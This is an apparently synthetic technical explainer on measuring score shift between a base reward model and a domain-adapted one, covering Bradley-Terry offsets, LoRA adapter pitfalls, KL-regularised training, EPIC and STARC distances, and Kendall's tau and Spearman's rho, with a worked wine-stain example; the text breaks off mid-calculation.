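# Comparing a Domain-Adapted Reward Model with Its Base Reward Model on General Prompts

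## What the two models are and how they are compared

A reward model is a neural network that scores a response to a prompt with a single number. A higher score means that people would be more likely to prefer the response. Companies that train chatbots use reward models in place of human raters, who cannot read the millions of answers that training produces. A general reward model covers prompts of every kind. Some teams train a general model further on preferences from one field, such as medicine, so that its scores match what people in that field value. This extra training changes the same weights that produce the scores for everything else, so a model tuned on medical questions may then score answers about cooking or travel differently.

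The *base reward model* is a general model, and the *adapted model* is the same model after further training on a specific domain. One way to compare them that takes little compute is to run both on the same general-domain responses and look at how their scores differ.

### How a reward model produces a score

Developers make a reward model out of a language model, usually one that already follows instructions. A language model ends in a large matrix that turns its internal state into a value for every token (word or word fragment) in its vocabulary. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, describe the conversion: take that matrix out and put a single vector, the scalar head, in its place. The score is then

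$$r(x, y) = w^{\top} h(x, y)$$

where x is the prompt, y the response, h the activation of the final layer at the last token of the text, and w the head. Whatever the network has computed about the answer reaches the score through that one position and that one vector.

*RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark study of reward models, found that a language model's post-training affected the quality of the reward model made from it, and that specific skills appeared to carry over. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Everyone Deserves a Reward*, like many others, call this language model the "base model". Below, *underlying language model* refers to this language model, and "base" always refers to the general reward model.

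Training data come as preference pairs: a prompt, two responses, and a label for the better one. The usual way to learn from them goes back to a 1952 paper on paired comparisons by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Their model turns the difference between two scores into a probability that the chosen response beats the rejected one:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

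The difference inside the brackets is the *margin*. Training lowers the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over all pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

When the margin is 0, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. A margin of 2 gives a probability of 0.88 and a loss of 0.13, while a margin of −2 gives a probability of 0.12 and a loss of 2.13. Pairs in the wrong order therefore account for most of the learning, and pairs that already have a wide, correct margin contribute almost nothing. This loss is still the default. NVIDIA's *Reward Model Training in NeMo RL*, the manual for one current training library, lists Bradley-Terry reward models as the only kind the library supports.

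The loss depends only on the differences between scores for responses to the same prompt, so adding 10 to every response's score for a prompt does not change it. A score of 4 therefore means nothing by itself, and two equally good reward models can have quite different average scores. Some training recipes limit this drift. For example, TRL, a training library from Hugging Face, has an optional term, off by default, that pulls scores towards zero by penalising the squared sum of the two scores in a pair. A team that turns it on only for the adaptation, and not for the base reward model, can expect average scores to shift for reasons unrelated to medicine.

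### What people use the scores for

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n selection. A language model writes several answers to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The result depends only on which answer ranks first.

The other main use of a reward model is in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For mathematics and similar tasks, a rule-based checker can often do the scoring. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) describes the learned reward model as the main tool for open-ended conversation, where answers are hard to check by rule, and reports that training on open-ended prompts with a reward model also brought large gains in reasoning and coding. *Language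 Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) got better results from a strong reward model than from either word overlap with a reference answer or checklists marked by a language model.

So a reward model's behaviour on general prompts can matter a good deal to whoever trains with it. It is less certain how much of a fault in the reward model would pass into the language model. Puri and Prakash deliberately corrupted two reward models, but they point out that they did not train a language model against either.

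### Domain adaptation and LoRA

Few teams could train a specialist reward model from scratch, because the data are scarce. Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DogeRM*, note that preference pairs for a specialist domain often need expert annotators, who are expensive, so they merge in domain knowledge from another model instead. Cheng and colleagues describe the more usual route in three stages: starting with a language model, training it into a general reward model on plentiful general preferences, and then training it further on a small set of domain preferences. They used fewer than 200,000 general comparisons. For the last stage, they had ChatGPT answer the same questions as a practitioner in each of four domains, including business and academia, and treated the answer from the matching domain as the preferred one. Results in *GRAM* (2025) suggest how much a general stage can help. A reward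 model pre-trained on 100,000 unlabelled general examples and fine-tuned on 5,000 labelled summarisation examples reached 71.6% accuracy, compared with 56.5% without the pre-training.

The two training stages can use very different amounts of data. Puri and Prakash adapted reward models that had been trained on 26 million curated preference pairs, using 1,000 pairs for the adaptation.

A common method for the last stage is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. The original weights stay frozen. Beside each selected weight matrix W, training adds the product of two thin matrices, so that the network computes with

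$$W' = W + s\,BA$$

where s is a fixed scaling factor. If W measures 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 32, then B is 4,096 by 32 and A is 32 by 4,096. Training adjusts about 262,000 numbers in place of 16.8 million, or 1.6%. The small matrices together make up the *adapter*, a separate file that Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format* describes as holding the adapter's parameters and none of the original model's.

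This is convenient for a comparison. Since W is untouched, switching the adapter off gives back the model as it was, and Hugging Face's *Models*, the reference page for the company's adapter library PEFT, documents a command that does exactly this. Puri and Prakash switched the adapter off in this way when they compared the network's internal activations before and after fine-tuning, so that the two versions differed only in the adapter. (In adapter software "base model" means whatever the adapter sits on, which in this case is the base reward model.)

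Switching off the low-rank matrices does not restore the base reward model if training has also changed the scalar head. Teams often train the head in full alongside the adapter, an option that Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* describes for any layer the user names. If the user lists the head as a module to save, the PEFT library's source code trains a copy and uses the original head when the adapter is off. Other software may not do this. The function in PyTorch's *disable_adapter* switches off only modules that carry adapter parameters, so a head trained in place would keep its trained weights. The supposed base scores would then come from the old network with the new head.

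How much harm this does depends on how far the reward head moved. Puri and Prakash found that the reward heads in their models turned by less than half a degree, but they caution that this small change may depend on their learning rate and their single pass through the data.

There are a few other ways to lose the base reward model. Hugging Face warns that once someone merges the adapter into the weights, the library can no longer switch it off. Some adapter initialisation methods (PiSSA, CorDA and OLoRA) change the original weights, so the adapter needs a conversion when saved if it is to work on the unmodified model. If a randomly initialised head isn't saved, loading the model creates a different random one, which gives completely different results according to Hugging Face's *Troubleshooting*.

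To check all of these at once, the team can load the base reward model from its original files, score a dozen responses, and compare the scores with those from the version with the adapter switched off. The scores should match apart from rounding differences. Full fine-tuning changes every weight and leaves no adapter to switch off, so in that case the team has to load both models from file anyway.

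### The comparison, step by step

The comparison starts with a fixed set of general-domain prompts and several candidate responses to each, called the *shared panel*. Reward models don't generate text, so the responses can come from any source, such as one language model sampled several times, several language models, or people. The texts must be chosen before anyone looks at the scores, and must not change afterward. Choosing the prompts is harder, because the comparison can only reveal changes on prompts that are in the panel.

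Next, both models score every response. They must receive exactly the same text, which is easy to get wrong. Reward models use a chat template, which puts markers around the user's turn and the answer. The score is computed from the last token, so a stray marker or line break at the end changes which token the head uses. The two models also need the same length limit, or a long answer may be cut differently for each. Cheng and colleagues cut inputs to 512 tokens, removing text from the left to keep as much of the response as possible, while Puri and Prakash trained with a limit of 2,048.

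Both models must also be scored at the same numerical precision. A team can train an adapter on weights compressed to four bits and later score with sixteen, as Puri and Prakash did for their benchmark runs, as long as both models are treated the same way in the comparison. If the base reward model runs at sixteen bits and the adapted model at four, rounding error becomes part of the apparent effect of the domain data. Hugging Face lists two other causes of stray differences. Dropout, used in training, randomly disables parts of the network unless the model is in evaluation mode, and merging an adapter into compressed weights can introduce rounding error. As a precaution, the team can score the panel twice with the base reward model to check whether the numbers repeat.

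Each row of the results holds a prompt, a response, the base score and the adapted score. The rows stay grouped by prompt so that scores are compared only between responses to the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry loss never compares answers to different prompts, so training gives no meaning to the difference between a score of 4 for an answer about wine stains and a score of 3 for an answer about train tickets. With 500 prompts and four responses each, there are six pairs per prompt and 3,000 in total. Pooling all 2,000 responses would produce 1,999,000 pairs, nearly all of them between answers to unrelated questions.

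The main reason to compare the models this way is that it needs no labels. A benchmark such as *RewardBench 2* measures accuracy, which requires someone to establish the right response to each prompt. The panel in the case just given takes 4,000 scoring runs and no annotation, so a team can build it from its own users' prompts and run it after every round of training. It can also detect changes that accuracy misses, because accuracy depends only on which response scores highest, not on how far ahead it is.

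The comparison can show whether, where and how the domain-adapted model has changed, but not whether it has become worse. The base reward model also makes mistakes, so a disagreement between the two may be a correction.

### One prompt, four responses

Suppose a team has adapted a general reward model to medicine, and the panel contains the prompt "How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt?" with four candidate responses. The scores in this example are invented.

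| Response | Base score | Adapted score |
|---|---|---|
| A: full method, step by step | 6 | 2.0 |
| B: shorter method, with a warning to test a hidden patch first | 4 | 2.4 |
| C: "Wash it soon with a stain remover" | 1 | 1.2 |
| D: instructions for cleaning a carpet | −3 | 0.4 |

The average score falls from 2 with the base model to 1.5 with the adapted model. The gap between the best and worst of the four scores shrinks much more, from 9 points to 2.

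A collapse of that size is plausible. Puri and Prakash trained one of their reward models on 1,000 pairs of medical answers in which both answers were sound and the politer one was labeled as preferred. They then scored 799 pairs of sound and harmful advice from eight domains. The sound answer's average lead fell from 37 points before the adaptation to 3 afterwards, although it still scored higher in about nine pairs out of ten. Both of the models they studied came from one laboratory and they ran most set-ups only once, so the factor by which the lead shrinks will surely differ elsewhere.

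The remaining change in the table is that the top two answers swapped places. A led B by 2 points before the adaptation and now trails it by 0.4, while the other five pairs keep their order. A system that picks the best of four would previously have sent the user A, the full method, and would now send B, the shorter one with the warning. The medical data may have taught the model to favour caution, or B may really be the better answer, but the scores alone are not enough to establish either.

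## Score shift: which changes in the numbers matter

In the wine-stain example, the average score fell, the gaps between scores shrank, and the top two answers swapped places. All three are forms of *score shift*, which means any change in scores from the base reward model to the adapted model. The swap changes which answer the user gets, but the fall in the average may not affect anything the user sees.

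### Why every prompt can have its own offset

Adding a constant to every score for one prompt leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, write this freedom as

$$\tilde r(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x)$$

where C can be any function of the prompt alone. The wine-stain prompt could have an offset of +40 and a prompt about train tickets an offset of −7, and no preference data would count against either.

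The same ambiguity arises wherever people use the Bradley-Terry model, for example in rating sports teams. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains that adding one constant to every competitor's strength leaves all the winning probabilities unchanged, so the strengths have no unique values without an extra constraint. A league usually has just one such constant, because chains of matches link all the teams. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the classical condition for this, which is that the comparisons must form one connected network. In reward model data, each preference pair compares two responses to the same prompt, so the data form thousands of separate networks, one per prompt, each with its own free constant.

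In practice the offsets are unlikely to vary erratically from prompt to prompt, since the same weights score every prompt and similar prompts tend to have similar offsets. Theory offers limited help here. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that results on regression with deep networks don't apply directly to the Bradley-Terry model, because a single network has to score every prompt and response.

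There is also some evidence that offsets can be similar across prompts. *Llama 2* (2023) compared reward models' scores with people's ratings of answers on a seven-point scale and found that the average scores followed the ratings. The paper concluded that a single answer's score could measure its quality, even though the models were trained with a pairwise loss. But the result concerns averages over many prompts, so it doesn't show that each prompt's offset is small or that the offsets would stay the same after further training.

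Scale is different because the loss depends on it. Multiplying every score by five raises a margin of 2 to 10, and the implied probability from 0.88 to above 0.9999. Changing the scale therefore changes the model's implied confidence, even when the order of the answers stays the same.

### Splitting the change into three parts

A straight-line fit separates the parts. For each prompt, write the adapted score as

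$$r_{\text{adapted}}(x, y) = c(x) + b\, r_{\text{base}}(x, y) + e(x, y)$$

c(x) is the prompt's offset, b is the slope, and e(x, y) is the residual, which is how far a response's score is from the line. Least squares estimates the slope from each score's deviation from its prompt's mean. In the example, the base mean is 2 and the adapted mean is 1.5.

| Response | Base score minus 2 | Adapted score minus 1.5 | Slope × base deviation | Residual |
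|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full method | 4 | 0.5 | 0.83 | −0.33 |
| B: shorter, with warning | 2 | 0.9 | 0.42 | +0.48 |
| C: one sentence | −1 | −0.3 | −0.21 | −0.09 |
| D: carpet instructions | −5 | −1.1 | −1.04 | −0.06 |

The products of the two deviations in each row add up to 9.6. The squared base deviations add up to 46, so the slope is 9.6 / 46, or about 0.21. The offset is 1.5 − 0.21 × 2, or about 1.08. The Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.92.

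B has the largest residual, with an adapted score 0.48 higher than the line predicts. The adapted scores have a much smaller scale than the base scores, which run from −3 to 6. Dividing the residual by the slope converts it to about 2.3 points on the base scale, which is more than the 2-point lead A used to have.

Neither an offset nor a positive slope can change the order of two answers to the same prompt. A *flip*, in which the two models order a pair in opposite ways, happens only when the residuals raise the lower-scored answer relative to the other by more than the shrunken margin. For A and B, the base margin of 2 shrinks to 0.42, but the residuals raise B's score by 0.82 relative to A's, so B scores 0.4 higher. Margin compression therefore makes flips easier unless the residuals shrink too.

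The slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations, so either a weak correlation or compression can lower it. In the example, the slope is 0.92 × 0.23, so nearly all of the drop from 1 to 0.21 comes from compression. An adapted model that shuffled the base scores at random would also have a slope near 0, but with no compression. Reporting the ratio of standard deviations next to the slope lets readers tell the two cases apart.

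### Selection and training

The offset and any positive slope don't affect best-of-n selection, so the system returns the same answer unless a residual changes which one scores highest. The slope does affect estimates of how much selection helps. *Llama 2* treats the gap between the highest and median scores among competing answers as the potential gain from picking the best. In the example, this gap falls from 3.5 to 0.8, but the drop is almost no evidence that selection has become less useful.

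Reinforcement learning does depend on the size of the margins. The usual objective rewards high scores but penalises the language model for moving away from where it started. For one prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting language model writes response y, and π(y) the probability after training. Training maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(x, y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

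The second sum is the KL divergence, a measure of how far π is from π₀, and β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best π, define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z(x). With this in place of r(x, y), the objective becomes

$$\beta \log Z(x) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

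The first term doesn't depend on π. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence between π and π\*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal. So π\* is the optimum, a result Wang and colleagues also use.

Adding C(x) to every score multiplies both the numerator of π\* and Z(x) by e^(C(x)/β), so the prompt offset cancels. A change of scale does not cancel, because dividing every score by five gives r/(5β) in the exponent, which is the same as keeping the scores and multiplying the penalty β by five.

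The next table shows the optimum for the wine-stain prompt, assuming the starting language model writes each of the four answers a quarter of the time.

| Response | Base scores, β = 1 | Adapted scores, β = 1 | Adapted scores, β = 0.209 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 87.6% | 31.8% | 12.8% |
| B | 11.8% | 47.5% | 86.9% |
| C | 0.6% | 14.3% | 0.3% |
| D | under 0.1% | 6.4% | under 0.1% |

With the old penalty, the adapted scores barely discourage the carpet instructions. Lowering the penalty in line with the slope fixes that, but it also amplifies the residual, so the language model now writes B nearly seven times as often as A. Retuning β can undo a change of scale but not a change of order, and lowering β makes the effects of a change of order larger.

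A fivefold change is large for normal tuning. *Llama 2* set the penalty for its two larger models at half that for the smaller ones. A team that replaces its base reward model with an adapted one but keeps the same β may therefore change its experiment substantially.

The offset cancels at the optimum and doesn't change the average update during training, but it can make individual updates noisier. *Llama 2* used PPO, an optimiser that draws a single answer per prompt in that set-up. With only one answer, a score raised by an offset of +40 can't be distinguished from the score of a very good answer, unless a second network has already estimated the typical score for that prompt.

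### Standardised scores

Some training methods remove both offset and scale before they use the scores. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), for instance, samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean score and divides by its standard deviation. In the example, the base scores become 1.18, 0.59, −0.29 and −1.47, and the adapted scores become 0.65, 1.17, −0.39 and −1.43. This removes the compression, so the remaining differences between the two sets come only from the residuals.

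The drawback is noise. An error of 0.1 in a score, from rounding or some other fault, is 3% of a standard deviation on the base scores and 13% on the adapted ones. The problem is worse when four answers are nearly equal, because standardisation stretches their tiny differences to full size even if they are meaningless. Noise that shrank with the margins would be harmless, but rounding error does not shrink with them. Between 32 and 64, the common sixteen-bit format bfloat16 can store scores only in steps of 0.25. With an otherwise harmless offset of 40, the 0.4-point difference between A and B would become 0.5, and a difference of 0.1 could vanish.

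*Llama 2* instead whitened the scores to improve stability and balance them properly with the KL penalty. Whitening normally means giving the scores a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across a batch. If the batch contains different prompts, this removes the average offset but not the differences between prompts' offsets. If those differences account for most of the standard deviation, whitening will not restore compressed margins either.

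*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) goes further and replaces each score with a quantile, which is the share of the starting language model's answers to the same prompt that score lower, with ties counting as half. Quantiles depend only on order, so they remove any distortion that preserves order, including nonlinear ones. They also discard how much better one answer is than another.

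### Thresholds and combined rewards

Systems that use a fixed threshold are the most vulnerable to score shift. Suppose a system rejects any answer that scores below 0. It rejects D when it uses the base reward model, but accepts D when it uses the adapted model, which gives D a score of 0.4. If the threshold is 3, the system accepts A and B with the base model and nothing with the adapted model.

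Meta's team used a threshold of this kind to combine a safety reward model with a helpfulness one. They converted the safety score to a value between 0 and 1, and used it in place of the helpfulness score whenever the safety score was below 0.15 or someone had tagged the prompt as potentially unsafe. On the team's safety test set, 89% of the responses under the threshold were unsafe, and the threshold caught 55% of all unsafe responses. A value of 0.15 corresponds to a raw score of about −1.73. An unsafe answer with a raw score of −4 is caught, but it would pass if its score shrank fivefold, to −0.8, or rose by 3, to −1. So anyone who adapts the safety model has to choose the threshold again using labelled data.

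When we add the scores of several reward models to compare answers to one prompt, each model's prompt offset still cancels, but a change in one model's scale can change which answer wins. Wang and colleagues describe two answers judged on two properties by their chance of beating a reference answer. The first answer has a 90% chance on both properties, while the second has 45% on the first property and 99% on the second. Converted into Bradley-Terry scores and added, both answers tie at 4.39. If an adaptation then shrinks the scores of the model for the second property fivefold, the sums become 2.64 and 0.72, and the first answer wins easily. If it shrinks the other model's scores instead, the second answer wins by the same amount. In both cases, the model whose scores shrank has lost most of its influence on the sum.

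Wang and colleagues object to simply adding the scores, even when they aren't compressed, because a high score on one property can make up for a poor one on another. They pass each score through a log-sigmoid curve, which flattens out for answers that are already good, and then add the results. The curve's output depends on the offset, so they first subtract the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. For harmlessness the reference is a stock refusal, and for helpfulness it is the estimated 85th percentile of 64 sampled answers. The subtraction removes the offset but not the compression, so a compressed score still falls on a different part of the curve.

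### Averages, histograms and what to report

The change in average score is a poor measure of these changes. In the example, the average fell by only 0.5 because a fitted offset of +1.08 partly cancelled a loss of 1.58 from compression. Adding 10 to every base score would not change the base model's loss, but the average would then have fallen by 10.5 with the same adapted scores.

Overlaid histograms of the two models' scores have a similar problem when they pool many prompts. The variance of the pooled scores is the variance between prompt means plus the average variance within prompts. Suppose the standard deviation is 5 between prompts and 2 within them, which gives 5.4 overall. If the adaptation shrinks the differences within prompts fivefold, to 0.4, the overall figure only falls to 5.0. The histogram narrows by just 7%, even though the change matters a great deal for training. If instead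 the differences between prompts disappear, the overall standard deviation falls from 5.4 to 2, even though the ranking and margins within each prompt are unchanged.

This second case is plausible. Puri and Prakash found that the spread of raw scores on a benchmark shrank three- to sixfold after narrow fine-tuning. They trained with the optional penalty that pulls scores towards zero (coefficient 0.01), which can narrow a pooled histogram by itself. But the penalty can't fully explain their result, because the margins within pairs collapsed too.

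A complete reversal of the ranking can also leave the histogram unchanged. A model that gave the four wine-stain answers −3, 1, 4 and 6 would have the same histogram as the base reward model but rank every pair in the opposite order.

Histograms have been useful all the same. In 2023, Meta's team experimented with a loss that demanded wider margins for clearer preferences:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r) - m\big)$$

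In the larger version, the margin m was 3 when annotators called one answer significantly better and 0 when the difference was negligible. A significantly better answer that led by 3 points therefore had the same loss as a tie would under the ordinary formula, so training pushed the two scores further apart. The histogram of scores split into two humps, and the split grew with m. Average accuracy hardly changed. It was 62.5% without the margin, 63.0% with the smaller version and 62.9% with the larger one. The team warned that PPO can be sensitive to this change in the scores and suggested more work on it. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Llama 3 dropped the margin because its benefit diminished with scale.

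Three figures describe score shift better than an average or a histogram. The first is the slope within prompts, estimated from the whole panel at once:

$$b = \frac{\sum_x \sum_y \big(r_{\text{base}} - \bar r_{\text{base}}(x)\big)\big(r_{\text{adapted}} - \bar r_{\text{adapted}}(x)\big)}{\sum_x \sum_y \big(r_{\text{base}} - \bar r_{\text{base}}(x)\big)^2}$$

where each bar stands for the mean over one prompt's responses. Four responses are too few for a reliable slope on a single prompt. A panel of 500 such prompts is enough to estimate one shared slope and 500 offsets with plenty to spare. The slopes of separate groups of prompts, such as cooking or coding, are worth a look as well.

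The next figure is the spread of the prompt offsets, for instance their standard deviation. It matters more than the average offset because moving a threshold once corrects a uniform offset but not offsets that differ from prompt to prompt. When the slope isn't 1, some of the spread comes from the base reward model's own arbitrary offsets. A team that uses no thresholds can mostly ignore the spread.

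The residual variance measures how far the adapted model's scores depart from a rescaled copy of the base model's. It should be given as a share of the adapted scores' variance within prompts, because the raw figure shrinks when the scores' scale does. In the example, the share is 15%. A negative slope would mean that the adapted model tends to reverse the base model's order. When the slope is positive, as it is here, any change in order must come from the residuals, so a reader would examine B first because its residual is large.

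### EPIC and STARC

Reinforcement learning researchers have built distance measures that ignore harmless differences between reward functions. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposed one called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It applies to an agent that receives a reward R(s, a, s′) when action a takes it from state s to state s′. Two reward functions count as equivalent if they differ only by a positive scale factor and by *potential shaping*, a bonus of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any function of the state and γ discounts future rewards.

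EPIC first rewrites each reward function in a standard form that removes the shaping:

$$R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random. A chatbot's answer, scored once as a whole, is the case with a single step: the prompt is the state, the response is the action and γ is 0. The shaping bonus reduces to −Φ(s), an arbitrary offset for each prompt, and the standard form reduces to

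$$r(x, y) - \mathbb{E}_{Y}\big[r(x, Y)\big]$$

which is the score minus the prompt's mean score. EPIC then takes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two sets of centred scores and turns it into a distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \rho}{2}}$$

The distance D is 0 for a perfect positive correlation, 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for a perfect negative correlation. In the example, ρ is 0.92, so D is about 0.20.

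Gleave and colleagues also prove that the distance bounds how much reward an agent can lose by optimising one function instead of the other. The bound is loose for a case this small. For the wine-stain prompt, it is more than 40 points on the base scale, while choosing B over A loses 2 points and the worst choice loses 9.

The experiments are more encouraging. In a simulated maze, agents trained on two learned reward functions at distances of 0.04 and 0.07 from the true one performed nearly the same as agents trained on the true one, while those trained on two functions at 0.57 and 0.78 performed poorly. Another function, designed to fool the measure, matched the true reward everywhere except near one false goal, where it gave a higher reward. Its distance was 0.02 on data from random movement, which rarely reached the false goal, and 0.40 on a mixture of random and expert movement. An agent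 trained on it performed very badly. A shared panel carries an equivalent risk if it leaves out a kind of prompt.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) criticises EPIC because its bound depends on the size of the rewards, which can be large even when an agent's choices make little difference to the reward it collects. The paper's family of measures puts each reward function into a standard form, divides by its size and measures the distance between the results. The paper proves that a small distance is necessary and sufficient for a low worst-case loss, relative to the range of outcomes an agent can achieve. In tests on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, one of these measures had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual loss, compared with 0.78 for EPIC.

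Most of that advantage comes from how rewards depend on the next state, which doesn't matter when there is one prompt and one answer. Centring each set of four scores, scaling it to length 1 and measuring the distance between the two sets gives 0.40, exactly twice the EPIC figure. The choice between the two measures therefore matters little here. The theorems in *STARC* also assume a discount strictly between 0 and 1, so they don't formally cover the single-step case, although Skalse and colleagues describe one-off choices as essentially analogous.

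With many prompts, both measures apply one scale to the whole panel. Suppose the adapted scores are an exact linear function of the base scores on every prompt, but the slope is 0.1 on half the prompts and 0.5 on the other half, and the base scores have the same spread in both halves. The correlation of the centred scores is then 0.83 and the EPIC distance is 0.29, which is larger than in the wine-stain example. The larger distance is appropriate for KL-regularised training, because the effective penalty under the adapted model differs fivefold between the two kinds of prompt. Best-of-n selection would choose the same answers with either model, because no pair of answers has changed order.

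## Rank agreement: Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho

Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho measure how closely two models agree on the order of the answers to a prompt, regardless of the offset or scale of their scores. Both range from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. In the wine-stain example, the base reward model ranks the answers A, B, C, D, and the adapted model ranks them B, A, C, D.

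### How the two statistics work

Kendall's tau counts pairs. A flip counts as a discordant pair, and a pair that both models order the same way counts as concordant. For n answers with N_c concordant and N_d discordant pairs,

$$\tau = \frac{N_c - N_d}{N}, \qquad N = \frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

Of the six wine-stain pairs, only A and B are discordant, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

If there are no ties, N_c is N − N_d. Tau is then 1 − 2N_d/N, which gives

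$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{N_d}{N} = \frac{1 - \tau}{2}$$

A tau of 0.67 means that one pair in six has flipped, a tau of 0.8 means one in ten, and a tau of 0 means half. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) note the same equivalence in *Signal and Noise* for their own measure, the share of pairs of training datasets that small and large language models rank in the same order.

Spearman's rho replaces each score with its rank within the prompt and takes the ordinary Pearson correlation of the ranks. Without ties, this simplifies to

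$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where d is the difference between an answer's two ranks. A and B each move by one place, so the sum is 2 and rho is 1 − 12/60, or 0.80. Tau and rho therefore give different numbers for the same single swap, and a threshold chosen for one doesn't suit the other.

Tau and rho also weight flips differently. Tau counts every flipped pair equally, while rho weights each one by how many places apart the base reward model ranked the two answers, because those distances add up to half the sum of d². With four answers, each flip lowers tau by 0.33 and lowers rho by 0.2 per place. Suppose the base order is A, B, C, D and the adapted order is B, A, D, C. Two pairs of neighbours have flipped, so tau is 0.33 and rho is 0.6. The order B, C, A, D also has two flips and a tau of 0.33, but A and C were two places apart, so rho falls to 0.4. Rho is better if large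 moves are the main concern. Tau is easier to interpret because it converts directly into a flip rate.

### Ties

Rounding can give two answers the same score, and margin compression makes such ties more common. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten public reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a one-word answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One model gave two versions of "Love" the same score, 4.281. All the scores above 4 in the published list for that model are multiples of 1/32, the step size of bfloat16 at that magnitude, so rounding is the likely cause of such ties.

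The formula for tau above divides by all pairs, including tied ones, and statisticians call it tau-a. A second version, tau-b, adjusts for ties:

$$\tau_b = \frac{N_c - N_d}{\sqrt{(N - T_{\text{base}})(N - T_{\text{adapted}})}}$$

Each T is the number of pairs that the corresponding model ties. If the adapted model had given A and B the same score, there would be five concordant pairs, no discordant pairs and one tie. Tau-a would be 5/6 (0.83) and tau-b would be 5/√30 (0.91). If both models had tied A and B, tau-a would still be 0.83, but tau-b would be 1.

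With tau-a, the flip-rate formula counts a pair that one model ties as half a flip. With tau-b, the result has no simple meaning. It is safer to count flips and ties separately, and to state which tau the software computes. The standard function in SciPy, a Python library, returns tau-b by default.

When a model gives every answer to a prompt the same score, tau-b is undefined but tau-a is 0. Dropping those prompts from the tau-b average would raise it by leaving out the cases where the adapted model can no longer distinguish between the answers.

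### The top answer

Neither Kendall's tau nor Spearman's rho shows whether the top-ranked answer changed. The table lists the three ways to swap two neighbours in the base order A, B, C, D.

| Adapted order | Tau | Rho | Same top answer? | Rank-biased overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, C, D | 0.67 | 0.80 | No | 0.50 |
| A, C, B, D | 0.67 | 0.80 | Yes | 0.88 |
| A, B, D, C | 0.67 | 0.80 | Yes | 0.96 |

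Swapping two adjacent answers in a ranking of four changes what a best-of-four system returns only if they are the top two. *Top-choice agreement* is the share of prompts for which both models rank the same answer first. Two models choosing at random would agree on one prompt in n on average, where n is the number of answers per prompt, so n has to be reported with the agreement rate.

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) shows how far apart the pairwise and top-choice figures can be. In this benchmark, exactly one of the four answers to each prompt fits the style the user asked for. One of the strongest reward models preferred the right answer to a wrong one in 70% of pairs, but ranked it above all three wrong ones only 49% of the time.

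Rank-biased overlap, a measure from research on search engines, is a compromise between tau and top-choice agreement. It looks at the top k answers in each list and takes the share O_k that the lists have in common, then averages over k with weights that shrink by a factor p at each step:

$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{k=1}^{n-1} p^{\,k-1} O_k \;+\; p^{\,n-1}$$

The last term covers all greater depths, where both lists contain the same n answers. The table uses p = 0.5, which puts half the weight on the top answer. A smaller p puts more weight there. The measure doesn't reach 0 for lists that contain the same answers, and a complete reversal of four answers still gets 0.21.

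A new top answer may also be nearly as good as the old one. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained reward models that differed only in their random seeds. Two of their largest models that shared the same pretraining gave the top score to the same summary out of 16 just 57% of the time. Yet by one model's scores, the other's top summary improved on a random summary by about 89% as much as its own top summary did. Most of those disagreements must have been between summaries that both models rated highly. The wine-stain swap is more serious because, by the base reward model's scores, B improves on the average answer by only half as much as A does.

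### The pooling trap

Suppose a panel has ten prompts with four responses each. The base model scores the responses 1, 2, 3 and 4 for the first prompt; 11, 12, 13 and 14 for the second; and so on up to 91, 92, 93 and 94. The adapted model gives the same sets of scores but reverses the order within every prompt, so the first prompt's responses get 4, 3, 2 and 1.

Pooling all 40 responses gives 780 pairs. The 60 pairs within prompts are all discordant. The other 720 compare answers to different prompts, and all of them are concordant because the prompts are so far apart. Pooled tau is therefore (720 − 60)/780, or 0.85. For rho, each prompt adds 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20 to the sum of squared rank differences, which gives

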